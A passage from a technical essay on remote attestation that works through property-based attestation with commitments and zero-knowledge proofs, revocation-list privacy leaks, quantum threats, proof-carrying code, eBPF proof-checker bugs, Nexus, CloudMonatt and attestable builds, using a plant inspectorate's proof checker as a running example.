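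People also found it hard to write down what they wanted certified. Sadeghi and Stüble observed that not even content providers, who had money at stake, could formally specify the properties they would demand. More recently, Protocol Labs' *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?* identified the biggest obstacle to clear expectations of attestation's value as the lack of clarity about which properties it provides. The property is easier to specify for a proof checker than for most programs, because the rules of its logic define exactly which proofs it may accept.

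## Can a device prove the property without revealing its software?

The inspectorate only needs to know whether the controller's checker is sound, but the hashes in a full report identify every program on the machine. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an early draft submitted to the IETF, Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) point out that an attacker can use a list of firmware and software versions to choose which known vulnerabilities to try. A later report can also confirm that an attack worked, for example if it contains a higher boot counter. An intruder who broke into the inspectorate's verifier could find out which of the 200 controllers still run checker 58.

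A full report also makes it easy to exclude rival products, as Sadeghi and Stüble feared. Chen and colleagues noted in 2006 that many banks already provided banking software for only one operating system. In a 2023 statement, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols, warned that requiring approved software for open services, such as email and the web, would lock users into a few applications and hamper security research. It preferred that devices attest specific properties, and it did not object to attestation for services that restrict access on purpose. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, asked the board to amend the statement because its wording might slow the adoption of useful security technologies.

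The argument about exclusion is weaker for the plant than the argument about attackers, because the inspectorate restricts access on purpose. Hiding the software also only partly prevents exclusion, since a company can still demand a property that only its own product is certified to have.

### Committing to a configuration

In Chen and colleagues' 2006 protocol, the controller proves that an issuer has certified its configuration, without revealing the certificate or the configuration. The TPM does one small step, and the host (the rest of the controller) does the remaining work.

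The TPM's step is to make a commitment, a number that fixes a value without revealing it:

C = g^cs h^r mod P

Here cs is the configuration, r is a random number, and "mod P" means the remainder after division by a large prime P. The numbers g and h are public, and their powers run through the same Q values before repeating. Anyone who makes commitments must not know which power of g equals h.

In a small example, P = 227, Q = 113, g = 4 and h = 9. The controller runs the repaired checker, so its register holds 61, and the TPM picks r = 20. Modulo 227, 4^61 is 169 and 9^20 is 176. Their product, 29,744, reduces to 7, so the commitment is 7, but other configurations could have produced the same value.

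| Configuration | r | 4^cs | 9^r | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (repaired checker 59) | 20 | 169 | 176 | 7 |
| 85 (rival checker 83) | 103 | 212 | 166 | 7 |
| 60 (faulty checker 58) | 106 | 99 | 23 | 7 |

Every configuration has exactly one r that leads to 7, so the inspectorate learns nothing from C, however powerful its computers.

A dishonest host might try to pass off 60 as 61 by finding a second r that fits the same commitment. With toy numbers, it can try all 113 possibilities. With the 1,632-bit P that Chen and colleagues chose, it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x from g^x mod P. This is because two different openings of one commitment would reveal which power of g equals h. In the toy example, the openings 61 and 85 reveal that 4^46 = 9.

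The TPM has to make the commitment because it reads its own register. If the host made it, a controller running checker 58 could commit to 61.

### A certificate that can be masked

The issuer signs the pair of configuration and property with a scheme by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, which lets the certificate's holder prove possession of it without showing it. The issuer multiplies two secret primes to get a 2,048-bit number n, and publishes n with four other numbers, R0, R1, S and Z. To certify that configuration cs has the property numbered ps, it picks a random prime e and a random v, and finds the A that satisfies

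Z = A^e R0^cs R1^ps S^v mod n

Finding A means taking an e-th root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. The strong RSA assumption is that nobody else can find such a root of a given number, even if they can choose e. The certificate consists of A, e and v, and anyone who has it can check the equation.

If the controller showed the same A at every attestation, the inspectorate could recognise the certificate. The host therefore masks the certificate by picking a new random w for each attestation and replacing A with A × S^w, and v with v − ew. Raising the new A to the power e adds a factor S^(ew), which the change to v cancels, so the equation still holds.

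### Proving that the two configurations match

The host still has to show, without revealing cs, that the masked certificate and the commitment contain the same configuration. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The method is easiest to follow for the commitment alone. The host picks two random masks, 10 and 30, and sends 4^10 × 9^30 mod 227, which is 75. The inspectorate replies with a random challenge, say 5. The host multiplies each secret by the challenge and adds the mask, which gives 10 + 5 × 61 = 315 and 30 + 5 × 20 = 130. The inspectorate then computes 4^315 × 9^130 and 75 × 7^5, both modulo 227. Both equal 221, so it accepts.

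The host would have answered 376 instead of 315 if the challenge had been 6. The difference is 61, so anyone who could answer both challenges would know the configuration. A host that does not know the configuration can prepare for at most one challenge, and real challenges have 160 bits. The answer 315 does not reveal 61 to someone who doesn't know the mask. A mask as small as 10 hides little, but the real protocol uses a 400-bit mask for a product of at most 320 bits.

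To link the certificate to the commitment, the host runs this proof on both equations at once, with the same mask and the same answer for cs. The inspectorate also checks that the answer is not too long. Powers of 4 repeat after 113 steps, so 61 and 174 give the same commitment. Without the length check, a host could use a certificate for the number 174 with configuration 61.

In practice the host computes the challenge itself instead of waiting for one, by hashing the commitment, the starting values of both proofs and the nonces. Changing any of these changes the result, so the host can't choose a challenge that suits it.

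1. The inspectorate sends a nonce.
2. The TPM picks r, commits to its register and signs the commitment together with the inspectorate's nonce and one of its own. It gives the result and r to the host.
3. The host masks its certificate and constructs the joint proof for the property that the inspectorate demanded.
4. The inspectorate checks the TPM's signature, then checks the proof against the issuer's public key.

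If the controller runs checker 58, its TPM commits to configuration 60. An honest and careful issuer has never certified 60, so the host cannot prove that it is certified. If the controller runs a certified configuration instead, the inspectorate learns that the configuration has a certificate for "accepts only valid proofs", but not whether it is 61 or 85.

The host knows the configuration and could disclose it, so the operator has to trust part of its own software to keep it secret. The protocol also doesn't hide which controller is attesting unless the TPM uses a separate anonymous signature scheme, but the inspectorate needs to know which controller it is anyway.

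### Checking against a hidden list of bad configurations

If the issuer certified 60 before anyone found the division by zero, the controller could still use that certificate without anyone seeing it. The host therefore also has to prove that its configuration is not on the revocation list.

For each revoked configuration cs_j, both sides compute G_j = C / g^cs_j. The host then picks a secret random number β and sends

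D_j = h^(rβ) × G_j^(−β) = g^(β(cs_j − cs))

If the controller's configuration is the revoked one, the exponent is zero and D_j is 1, so the inspectorate rejects the controller. Otherwise D_j is some other number. With β = 5 and 60 on the list, a controller at 61 sends 182, while a controller at 60 has to send 1. The host also sends F = f^r, where f is another public number, and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed everything from the r and cs inside the commitment.

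Attestation takes more computation and data as the list grows, because every entry needs its own D_j of up to 204 bytes, which both sides have to process. A few entries add little, but each certificate covers a whole configuration, and one flawed library can occur in many configurations. With six components and four versions of each, a flaw in one version affects up to 4^5 = 1,024 configurations, which adds up to about 209 kilobytes of D_j values to each attestation.

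As published, the check also leaks the configuration once the list has two entries, because the host uses the same β for both. Dividing D_1 by D_2 cancels cs and leaves g^(β(cs_1 − cs_2)). The inspectorate knows the difference between the two revoked configurations, so it can calculate g^β. It can then raise g^β to the power cs_1 − x for each known configuration x until the result equals D_1. In the toy, revoking 60 and 96 produces the values 182 and 222, from which the inspectorate gets g^β = 116. Trying x = 61 gives 182, which matches D_1. Using a fresh β for every entry would prevent this but make the proof longer. The leak doesn't help a revoked configuration pass.

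### The security theorem

According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, the protocol is a secure property-based attestation system in the random oracle model if the discrete logarithm and strong RSA assumptions hold. The model treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can query. Cryptographers often use this idealisation, although real hash functions are fixed programs.

The proof compares the protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted party enforces two guarantees. The first is that only a platform with a genuine TPM and a certified configuration can pass, and the second is that the verifier can't work out which configuration the platform has. For every attack on the real protocol, the proof constructs an equivalent attack on the imaginary one. Because of the leak, the second guarantee can't extend to the published revocation check when the list has two or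 more entries. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the certificates are true. If the issuer wrongly certifies 60, the controller can pass with its faulty checker without revealing its configuration.

### What an ordinary TPM can do

The 2006 protocol requires the TPM only to generate a random number, perform some modular exponentiation and produce a signature. Chen, Löhr and colleagues noted in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (2008) that existing chips could perform all of these operations but had no standard command to commit to a stored configuration and sign the result. An ordinary quote is unsuitable because it lets the verifier check the register values. Manufacturers could add the command with a firmware change, but owners can't program the chip themselves. The Trusted Computing Group's March 2026 announcement of a new TPM specification describes several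 additions, but not this command.

Debes (2022), in *Convincing Without Revealing*, designed a protocol that works with the TPM's existing authorised policies. A central manager, called the orchestrator, certifies a signing key in the device's TPM and approves its use only while the device is in a stated configuration. The verifier sends a nonce, and a valid signature shows that the device is in an approved state without revealing which. At the plant, the TPM would sign with the key at 61 but not at 60. Approvals also need a time-limited authorisation, so the approval for 60 should not stay usable forever. Debes ran the protocol on software and hardware TPMs. However, the orchestrator knows every device's configuration and has to approve each update.

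### Quantum attacks

A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor n and solve the discrete logarithm problem. An attacker who factored n could issue certificates for any configuration, and one who found which power of g equals h could open a commitment to 60 as if it were 61. The TPM's RSA signatures could also be forged, so an inspectorate could no longer trust any of the protocol's proofs. Hash functions are less vulnerable, but *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) recommends longer ones such as SHA-384 or SHA-512 for measurements.

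Quantum attacks threaten secrecy less than authenticity. The number 7 is equally consistent with every configuration, so an attacker who recorded it today could not work out the configuration from it later. The revocation check is an exception, because a quantum attacker could compute r from F = f^r and then use r to find cs.

The new TPM specification supports ML-DSA, a signature scheme that should resist quantum attacks, for attestation keys. Certification for such chips was not yet available in August 2026, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026). For older chips, D'Onghia and Lioy propose that the operating system's TPM driver wrap each quote in a second, quantum-resistant signature. They have only designed this, and the outer signature would be no more reliable than the kernel that adds it. Even with a quantum-resistant TPM signature, the 2006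 protocol would still need replacements for its certificate and commitment.

### Agreeing on a list instead of trusting an issuer

Two companies that want to communicate privately may not want to rely on an outside certifier. The 2008 protocol uses no certificates. The controller and the inspectorate first agree on a list of configurations acceptable to both. The controller then proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which one it is.

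The TPM commits to the register and signs the commitment as before. For each listed configuration cs_j, both sides compute y_j = C / g^cs_j. In the toy example, with C = 7 and a list containing 61 and 85, these values are 176 and 166. Each value is a public key, and its private key is the exponent that produces it from 9. The host has the private key for 176 = 9^20 because the TPM gave it r = 20. At realistic sizes, it could not find the private key for 166. A controller whose real configuration was missing from the list would have none of the private keys.

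The host then makes a ring signature, which shows that the signer has one of several private keys but not which one. The signature contains a challenge for every key on the list, and the challenges have to add up to a hash value that the host can't predict. The host can invent answers for every key but its own by choosing those challenges in advance. The sum fixes the last challenge, and the host needs the matching private key to answer it.

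The TPM's work stays the same however long the list is, but the host's signature grows with the list. With the suggested 160-bit values, a list of 4,096 configurations requires about 82 kilobytes. A Merkle tree can shorten such proofs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests using one for a related task, in which a virtual machine proves that its virtual TPM's certificates come from an approved cloud provider without revealing details such as the data centre's region. According to the proposal, the main difficulty would be persuading cloud providers to publish the data for the tree.

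Chen and colleagues proved that the 2008 protocol hides the configuration even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Quantum computers therefore couldn't be used to recover the configuration from recorded attestations, although they could still be used to forge new ones.

The protocol does without a certifier by defining a configuration as having the property if and only if it is on the agreed list. If both sides wrongly put 60 on the list, the protocol treats checker 58 as having the property. Somebody still has to examine each configuration, and Chen and colleagues concede that the two sides may have to delegate this to others. But each side can choose whom to ask, so they don't need one authority that everybody trusts. Imamura therefore argues that the 2008 design removes the trusted party only at the level of the protocol. The design cannot help if nobody independent may inspect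 the code, as with proprietary software.

The list is also another allowlist, so it has all the same problems with updates. Chen and colleagues suggest that the controller could propose a list and the inspectorate could select from it. But if the controller's proposal changes overnight from 60 and 85 to 61 and 85, the inspectorate can guess that the controller has just installed 61.

### When there is little to hide among

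A proof that the configuration is one of two leaves the inspectorate with an even chance of guessing which. But if 190 of the 200 controllers run the first company's checker, guessing that company will be right 95% of the time, however long the list is. The same applies to the 2006 protocol, where proving a property reveals the configuration if the issuer has certified only one configuration for that property.

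Repeated questions narrow the choice further. If the controller proves on Monday that it is running 61 or 85, and on Tuesday that it is running 61 or 12, it must be running 61 unless it changed in between. In the 2006 protocol, the two sides may negotiate the revoked list, so a curious verifier could put half of the sound configurations on it and see whether the controller's proof fails. Ten such questions can single out one configuration from 1,024. Chen and colleagues recommend that the controller refuse small lists and follow a privacy policy that prevents this kind of questioning. In *On privacy of property-based remote attestation*, Li, He and colleagues (2009) also found that attesting a property does not by itself keep the configuration private, and described three ways a malicious verifier could analyse it.

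A verifier may be able to identify a device's operating system without the attestation, because operating systems respond differently to network traffic and scanning tools such as nmap can detect these differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006 and left it outside their protocol's scope.

Perhaps three companies sell checkers suitable for the plant, and each controller runs a recent version of one of them. Hiding the configuration from the inspectorate would therefore give little protection, and it would also require long proofs and a non-standard TPM command. Hiding it makes more sense for consumer devices, where millions of people have many different configurations and a service has no good reason to know which one each person has.

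### After an accident

If a pipe bursts, investigators will want to know exactly which checker approved the valve setting. The inspectorate can look this up if it stored ordinary quotes and logs, but proofs that hide the software's identity would alone show only that the controller had a certified configuration, which is of little help if the certificate was wrong.

The commitment offers a partial solution. If the host keeps cs and r, the operator can later hand over their values, 61 and 20, and the investigators can check that they produce the 7 that the TPM signed before the accident. To show falsely that the controller was running 85, the operator would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. But an operator who wanted to hide what the controller was running could delete r. To guard against this, the inspectorate could demand a copy of both numbers at each attestation, encrypted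 so that only an independent investigator could read it. The controller would then also have to prove that the encrypted copy was correct.

*Remote Attestation with Constrained Disclosure* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the device reveals selected entries of its measurement log and uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of disclosing the whole log. The controller could show the entry for its checker and hide the other programs. This suits the inspectorate's purpose better than hiding everything, although a flaw in a hidden library might have caused the accident.

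Ounsworth and colleagues assume that the verifier needs detailed evidence and focus on what the relying party learns. The controller encrypts its evidence for a trusted verifier, which sends the relying party only a short result, such as "baseline satisfied". If more precision is needed, the result can include a zero-knowledge proof that the firmware is at least a required version. They want verifiers to have rules for retention, logging and audits, because encryption doesn't stop an authorised recipient from keeping what it has read.

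At the plant, a separate body would do the verifier's job. It would keep the full logs under strict access rules and open them after an accident. The inspectorate would get its answer every day without storing a list of vulnerable controllers. This works with existing TPMs and needs no new cryptography. However, the separate body would then hold the list an intruder would want, and the operators would have to trust it to protect their secrets.

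## Can the device check the property itself?

In every scheme so far, somebody examined the controller's software in advance and then listed its hash or signed a certificate for it. The controller could instead contain a trusted program that examines the proof checker on the spot and reports the result. The developers could then release checker 59, and the rival company checker 83, without waiting for anyone to approve a hash.

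### Semantic attestation

Haldar and colleagues proposed using a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs, to check the property. A Java program consists of bytecode, a list of instructions for an imaginary computer, and the virtual machine carries them out on the real one. Bytecode keeps much of the program's structure, including its data types, so it is easier to analyse than ordinary machine code. The virtual machine also controls the program's entire execution, so it can monitor the program's inputs and actions.

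In semantic remote attestation, the remote party sends its own checking code, which can analyse the program, watch it run, or test the underlying computer. The virtual machine then signs the result, which can be more than a pass or a fail. For example, a server that learns that a client has two of three required properties can keep dealing with it but rely on it less.

The first of their two prototypes was a file-sharing network modelled on Gnutella, whose members accept each other's messages without checking them. An attacker can therefore flood the network with false offers of files that all point to one victim's machine. The researchers changed Java's network code to pass every outgoing message to a small program, the protocol watcher. When a computer announced that it belonged to the network, the watcher checked that the message gave the computer's own address. When the computer offered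 a file, the watcher checked that the file existed on that computer.

Sending 5,000 messages and their replies between two machines took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds, with or without the watcher. Each exchange took about 2 milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay, so the test shows that simple checks add little to the total time when communication is slow. The test did not measure how long a demanding analysis would take. The watcher also couldn't yet handle messages that one member relays for another.

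The second prototype was for a project in which volunteers' computers search for large Mersenne primes, prime numbers of the form 2^n − 1. The project's server gives the heaviest calculations to the fastest machines, and most of the work needs accurate arithmetic with fractions. The researchers' test suite timed a Fourier transform, the step that needs the most computation, and measured the accuracy of the sine and cosine functions it uses. The server could then choose suitable work for each machine and estimate how accurate the answers would be. The tests measured only the computer's speed and accuracy, so a client on a fast, accurate machine could still return an invented answer.

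Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so the chain of signatures in both prototypes began with the operating system. Anyone who controlled the operating system could have forged the results. The researchers saw no conceptual difficulty in extending the chain down to a chip, but the verifier would still need reference hashes for the virtual machine and the software beneath it. It would also need hashes for Java's standard libraries, because an attacker could weaken the library class that enforces the virtual machine's security rules without changing the virtual machine itself.

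The inspectorate could send the plant a watcher that blocks any command to open the valve unless the proof checker has just reported success. This would stop a program that bypasses the checker, but it would not stop checker 58 from accepting a proof that divides by zero. To detect that mistake, the watcher would have to check the proof itself, and the plant would no longer need checker 58. Analysing the checker's code might find the mistake, but in 2004 few analyses addressed the properties a remote server would need to verify, because researchers had mostly designed them to protect a computer from incoming code.

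### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to move most of the analysis off the device. The device's owner publishes a safety policy that defines what a program may do. The program's producer proves that the program obeys the policy and ships the proof with the binary. The device checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

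Suppose that a device stores four pressure readings of 8 bytes each, starting at address a. Its policy lets a program read at addresses a, a + 8, a + 16 and a + 24, and nowhere else. The program receives a whole number i, which is zero or more, and returns one reading:

1. If i is greater than 3, go to step 4.
2. Read the value at address a + 8i.
3. Return that value.
4. Return 0.

The device works backwards through the program and collects what each step requires. Steps 3 and 4 require nothing. Step 2 requires a + 8i to be a permitted address. Step 1 lets the program reach step 2 only if i is at most 3. The device therefore arrives at this formula, called the verification condition:

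for every whole number i ≥ 0: if i ≤ 3, then a + 8i is a permitted address

The producer's proof lists the cases. If i is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the address is a, a + 8, a + 16 or a + 24, and the policy permits all four. The device only has to check these steps.

If an intruder changes the 3 in step 1 to 4, the formula also covers i = 4, which gives the forbidden address a + 32. The formula is now false, so it has no valid proof. If the intruder changes the 3 to 2, the new formula is true and the intruder can supply a proof of it. The altered program never returns the fourth reading, but it still can't read outside the table. Necula concluded that any tampering is either detected or harmless with respect to the policy, so the device doesn't need a signature or a certifier. The owner has to trust only the policy and the software that checks proofs against it.

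The guarantee holds only with respect to the policy, so a proof checker that accepts everything can still obey a memory-safety policy. To exclude it, the policy would have to define what it means to accept only valid proofs, and the developers would have to prove that their machine code does this. Loops make the proof harder, because the developers have to find a statement that stays true on every iteration. Necula's examples were small, such as a function that adds up a list. He thought it unlikely that proving programs correct one by one would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs automatically.

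### Thirteen bugs in a checker

The idea has returned in Linux, whose kernel lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF after running its own analysis to make sure they are safe. This analysis sometimes rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up n bytes. The second starts at byte n and takes up at most 800 − n bytes, so it ends at byte 800 or earlier. The kernel's analysis establishes only that the second record's starting point and length each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

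Sun (2025) proposed a remedy to the Linux developers in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a set of 17 patches. When the kernel's analysis can't establish that a step is safe, software outside the kernel does the hard reasoning and returns a proof for the kernel to check. In the buffer example, a 33-step, 852-byte proof shows that the starting point and the maximum length always add up to 800.

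The kernel then depends on about 5,000 lines of C code that check such proofs. While defining precisely what this code should do, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong. For certain kinds of proof step, it accepted the conclusion the user supplied without checking it. Other bugs made the kernel read or write outside the proper memory bounds. The researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check.

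Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the required safety condition holds. They also proved that its C code follows the specification, uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the input size. Keel rejected the forged proofs, loaded the same real programs as the old checker, and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. Users still have to trust the part of the kernel that writes the formula to be checked, the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C subset, the specification of the kernel functions Keel calls, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Necula's claim that only the checker and the policy need to be trusted is therefore broadly right, but both can contain serious mistakes.

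A proof of this kind protects the device that checks it. The inspectorate, in another city, would have only the controller's report that it had checked a proof, and would need a reason to believe that report.

### Logical attestation in Nexus

Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues built Nexus, an operating system in which such reports are formulas in a logic (*Logical Attestation*, 2011). A single argument in Nexus can combine delegation, code analysis and code control.

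Each statement in the logic has the form "A says S", which attributes the statement S to a program, person or organisation A. If A "speaks for" B, whatever A says counts as B's statement too.

In one example, the owner of a sensitive file wants no program to copy its contents to the disk or the network. Process 12 asks to read the file. Process 30 runs IPCAnalyzer, which traces the communication channels between processes. In Nexus, the disk and network drivers are separate processes, so a program with no chain of channels to them cannot send the information out.

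| Step | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process 30 speaks for IPCAnalyzer | The kernel says so |
| 2 | Process 30 says that process 12 has no path to the file system | Its analysis |
| 3 | Process 30 says that process 12 has no path to the name server | Its analysis |
| 4 | IPCAnalyzer says that process 12 has neither path | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The safety certifier says that process 12 is safe | Step 4, and its rule that a process with neither path is safe |

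The owner's rule for the file requires step 5, a request from the process to open the file, and a date before 19 March. Process 12 must supply the proof, and a component called the guard only checks it. The guard took less than a millisecond to check proofs of fewer than 15 steps, and every practical proof the researchers wrote was that short.

A signed statement that the date is before 19 March would eventually become false, so Nexus queries a trusted clock each time. The clock's yes-or-no answer goes only to the guard that requested it, so nobody can store it and reuse it after that date.

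Sirer and colleagues also describe a film player. The viewer can choose any player and send the film company a statement that an analyser found no way for the player to write to the disk or the network. The statement doesn't have to include the player's hash.

This kind of analysis would suit part of the plant's problem. The inspectorate could require that every path to the valve's driver go through the proof checker, and the controller could verify this again after each update. The analysis would not show whether the checker accepts only valid proofs.

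### Health reports for rented machines

In cloud computing, a virtual machine is a simulated computer that a customer rents, and several of them share one physical server. A customer may want to know whether other virtual machines on the server are stealing processor time or secrets, but can't inspect the server. *CloudMonatt* (Zhang and Lee, 2015) presents a system that translates measurements from the server into statements about the virtual machine's "security health". The customer names a property, a separate attestation server decides which measurements are needed to check it, and the physical server collects and signs them. The attestation server then interprets the results and sends a signed report back through the cloud's control system.

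| Property | Measurement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine started with the right software | Hashes of the server's software and of the virtual machine's image | They match the expected values |
| No hidden program is running | A list of running tasks, read from outside the virtual machine | It matches the list that the virtual machine's own operating system gives |
| No secret is leaking through processor timing | How long the virtual machine holds the processor each time, sorted into 30 counters | One peak is normal, two suggest a leak |
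| The customer is getting enough processor time | The time the virtual machine actually ran | A very small share of real time suggests an attack |

In the timing leak, a malicious program inside the customer's machine holds the processor for a long time to send a 1 and a short time to send a 0, and a neighbouring machine reads the signal by timing its own work. Zhang and Lee's version sent 200 bits per second. The counters recorded two peaks, one for each signal, whereas a normal machine produced a single peak at 30 milliseconds. In Zhang and Lee's attack on processor time, a neighbour made the victim's programs run more than ten times slower.

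These reports provide evidence about a property but do not prove it. A spy could signal through the shared memory cache instead of the processor, and the 30 counters would not register it. Zhang and Lee say that other channels need their own counters. A low share of processor time might also mean that the virtual machine had little to do. Launching a virtual machine takes about 20% longer with the system, but checking processor time every five seconds caused no measurable slowdown.

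The customer also has to trust the cloud company, its control system, the attestation server, and the measuring components on each physical server. The prototype used a software emulator instead of the special hardware the design calls for.

### The regress

All these designs let a device report on what a program does instead of which file it is. One might therefore hope to do without hashes entirely. The following argument concludes that this is impossible:

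1. A device's report about a program's behaviour comes from other software, such as an analyser, a monitor or a proof checker.
2. A fake analyser can send the same report as a real one, so the inspectorate has to identify the software that sent it.
3. The inspectorate can identify that software by its hash, by a key that the hardware protects, or by a further report about the analyser's own behaviour.
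4. A further report comes from still more software, which the inspectorate must identify in turn.
5. This chain cannot go on forever, because the device has only so many programs. It cannot go round in a circle either, because an attacker who replaced every program in the circle could make them all vouch for one another.
6. The inspectorate therefore has to identify at least one piece of software by a hash or a hardware key.

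Three designs that check properties on the device still rely on hashes of its software. Haldar and colleagues attest the virtual machine by its hash. Nexus signs its statements with a key that the TPM releases only if the TPM's registers show that the right kernel has started. CloudMonatt gives each physical server a permanent identity key and hashes the server's software at startup.

Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, builds the same structure into a mathematical model. Every component's measurements trace back to a root of trust, and no component can measure itself, even indirectly. Therefore no program can measure the root, because the root would then be measuring itself through that program. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, end the chain of measurements at the firmware that starts the machine and assume that nobody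 has tampered with it.

Premise 3 leaves out software-based attestation, in which the verifier knows exactly how fast the device's hardware can compute an answer and treats a late answer as a sign of tampering. This replaces the hardware key with an assumption about speed, and Sirer and colleagues object that the method requires intricate knowledge of the hardware. The method still does not identify software by what the software does.

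The argument also applies only when the inspectorate has to rely on the report. If a volunteer's computer reports that 23 divides 2^11 − 1, the server can confirm it with one division (2,047 = 23 × 89), whatever software the volunteer was running. The inspectorate could also recheck every proof that the controller accepted. But it would usually do so after the valve had moved, and a stored proof doesn't show that the controller waited for the checker's result.

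The inspectorate still needs a list of hashes, as with Poritz and colleagues' proxy, but the list can be short. If three companies together release 36 new proof checkers a year, all running on one virtual machine with four releases a year, the inspectorate has to approve only the four new versions of the virtual machine, plus any changes to the operating system beneath it. The saving depends on the lower layers changing less often than the programs on top. It may not be worth much for proof checkers, because a Java virtual machine and its libraries are far larger than a proof kernel and need their own security updates.

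The analyser's hash also doesn't show that the analyser works correctly, so somebody still has to examine it or prove it correct. One careful examination can then serve every program that the analyser checks.

### Before loading and during execution

A check before loading can cover everything a program might later do. The proof about the four pressure readings holds for every value of i, including values nobody has tried. But it assumes that the program stays as it was loaded and that the processor and kernel work correctly. If an intruder uses a flaw in the kernel to change the 3 to a 4 in memory, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the running program. Some checks cover less. The analyser in Nexus, for example, reports only the channels that exist when it runs, and a process might open another later.

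Monitoring covers what happens when a program runs, including inputs and events that no analysis could predict. A monitor that takes measurements at intervals can miss what happens between them, while one that intercepts every action can block a forbidden action before it takes effect. In Nexus, all of a program's requests to the system can pass through such a monitor. Sirer and colleagues found that monitoring cut a web server's throughput by about half in the worst case, but by only 6% when the system reused earlier decisions. The monitor protects future actions only while it remains intact, and it can enforce only rules that it can check from what it observes. For example, it can stop the valve from opening without a proof, but it can't guarantee that the checker will accept the next valid proof.

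Analyzing a program and rewriting it can each handle some cases the other misses. To confine Python web applications to a few safe libraries, Sirer and colleagues needed both. An analysis before loading confirmed that an application imported no other libraries. But a Python program can look up the import function while it runs and use it to load another library, so a second tool rewrote the calls that made this possible.

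The order of the checks matters too. Rowe describes a company network that admits a computer only after a virus scan. Since an intruder may have corrupted the scanner, another component measures it. If the scan comes first, the intruder can corrupt the scanner weeks in advance, let it report that all is well, and restore it just before the scanner is measured. Measuring the scanner first forces the intruder to corrupt it in the short time before the scan or attack something deeper. Rowe proved more generally that when a system measures its deeper parts first, an attacker can corrupt a component unnoticed only by recently corrupting something that its measurement depends on, or by corrupting something deeper still.

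Thomas and colleagues applied these ideas to a Linux machine that passes emails from a restricted network to an open one. Hashes cover the boot sequence, and the kernel refuses to start an important program if its hash is wrong. Each email gets its own new processes, so a malicious message that takes over one process cannot affect the next email. The kernel has to keep running, so a tool called LKIM repeatedly checks the kernel's code and data in memory for signs of tampering. These measures slowed the machine by about 1.3%.

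The controller could likewise start a fresh copy of the proof checker for each proof, so that a proof designed to exploit a bug could not corrupt the checker for later ones. It could also have LKIM examine the kernel just before each valve movement. But LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is examining, so an intruder who knew the tool well could feed it false data. Thomas and colleagues recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine to prevent this. Even then, an intruder could alter the kernel between the last measurement and the opening of the valve, and Thomas and colleagues' guarantees do not cover an attacker fast enough to time an attack to the attestation.

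## Can an attested build or audit replace the certifier?

The developers could analyse the program once, before the release, inside a TEE on a server rather than on the controller. The TEE would sign a statement of which analyser ran, on which code, and what it reported. This statement would serve as the property certificate, and the controller would need only an ordinary hash measurement. The certifier would be a program whose hash the inspectorate could check.

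This would help most when the source code is secret. Suppose the rival company refuses to publish the source of checker 83. The inspectorate then can't rebuild the checker, so it has to trust either the company or a laboratory the company has let in. To avoid relying on either, it needs evidence that checker 83 was built from particular source code and that this code passes an audit.

### Building inside a TEE

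*Attestable Builds*, by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), supplies the first kind of evidence. A small trusted program inside the TEE hashes the source code before the build starts and hashes the binary when the build ends. It then obtains an attestation report that covers both hashes and the TEE's launch measurement. The build runs in a sandbox because projects often come with scripts that run during the build, and a malicious script might otherwise falsify the record. In the researchers' tests, the system added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take 14% longer.

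To check the report, the inspectorate verifies a signature and compares a few hashes. It doesn't repeat the build, so the build doesn't have to be reproducible. This matters because few builds are reproducible. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of TEE software and could reproduce the measurements of only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. For 88 deployments, the makers had not published both the source code and a binary or measurement to compare it with. Only one of the 12 developers interviewed called reproducibility a priority. Attestation can add assurance even when a build is reproducible, because comparing finished binaries doesn't verify what happened while the build was running, as Muto and Suzaki (2026) point out in *Attestable Build Chain*.

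The inspectorate must know the measurement of the genuine build program. Otherwise the company could run a modified version that records whatever hashes the company chooses. As Arko and Asad note in *Kettle* (2026), Hugenroth and colleagues recommended using a reproducible build for the first copy of that program, but left this step to future work.

### Kettle and its allowlist

Kettle is an open-source build system that takes this step. Its releases are reproducible, and so is the confidential virtual machine that runs it. A project must come with a lockfile, which fixes the version and hash of every library the project uses. Kettle fetches the source and the libraries, stops if a library's hash differs from the lockfile, and runs the project's usual build commands. It then writes the hashes of the source, libraries, compiler and finished files into a provenance document. The processor signs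 a report containing the hash of that document and a nonce from whoever ordered the build.

A company with secret source code can first get an attestation report from the virtual machine. Once the company has confirmed that the machine runs a genuine Kettle release and started up for this request, it sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine.

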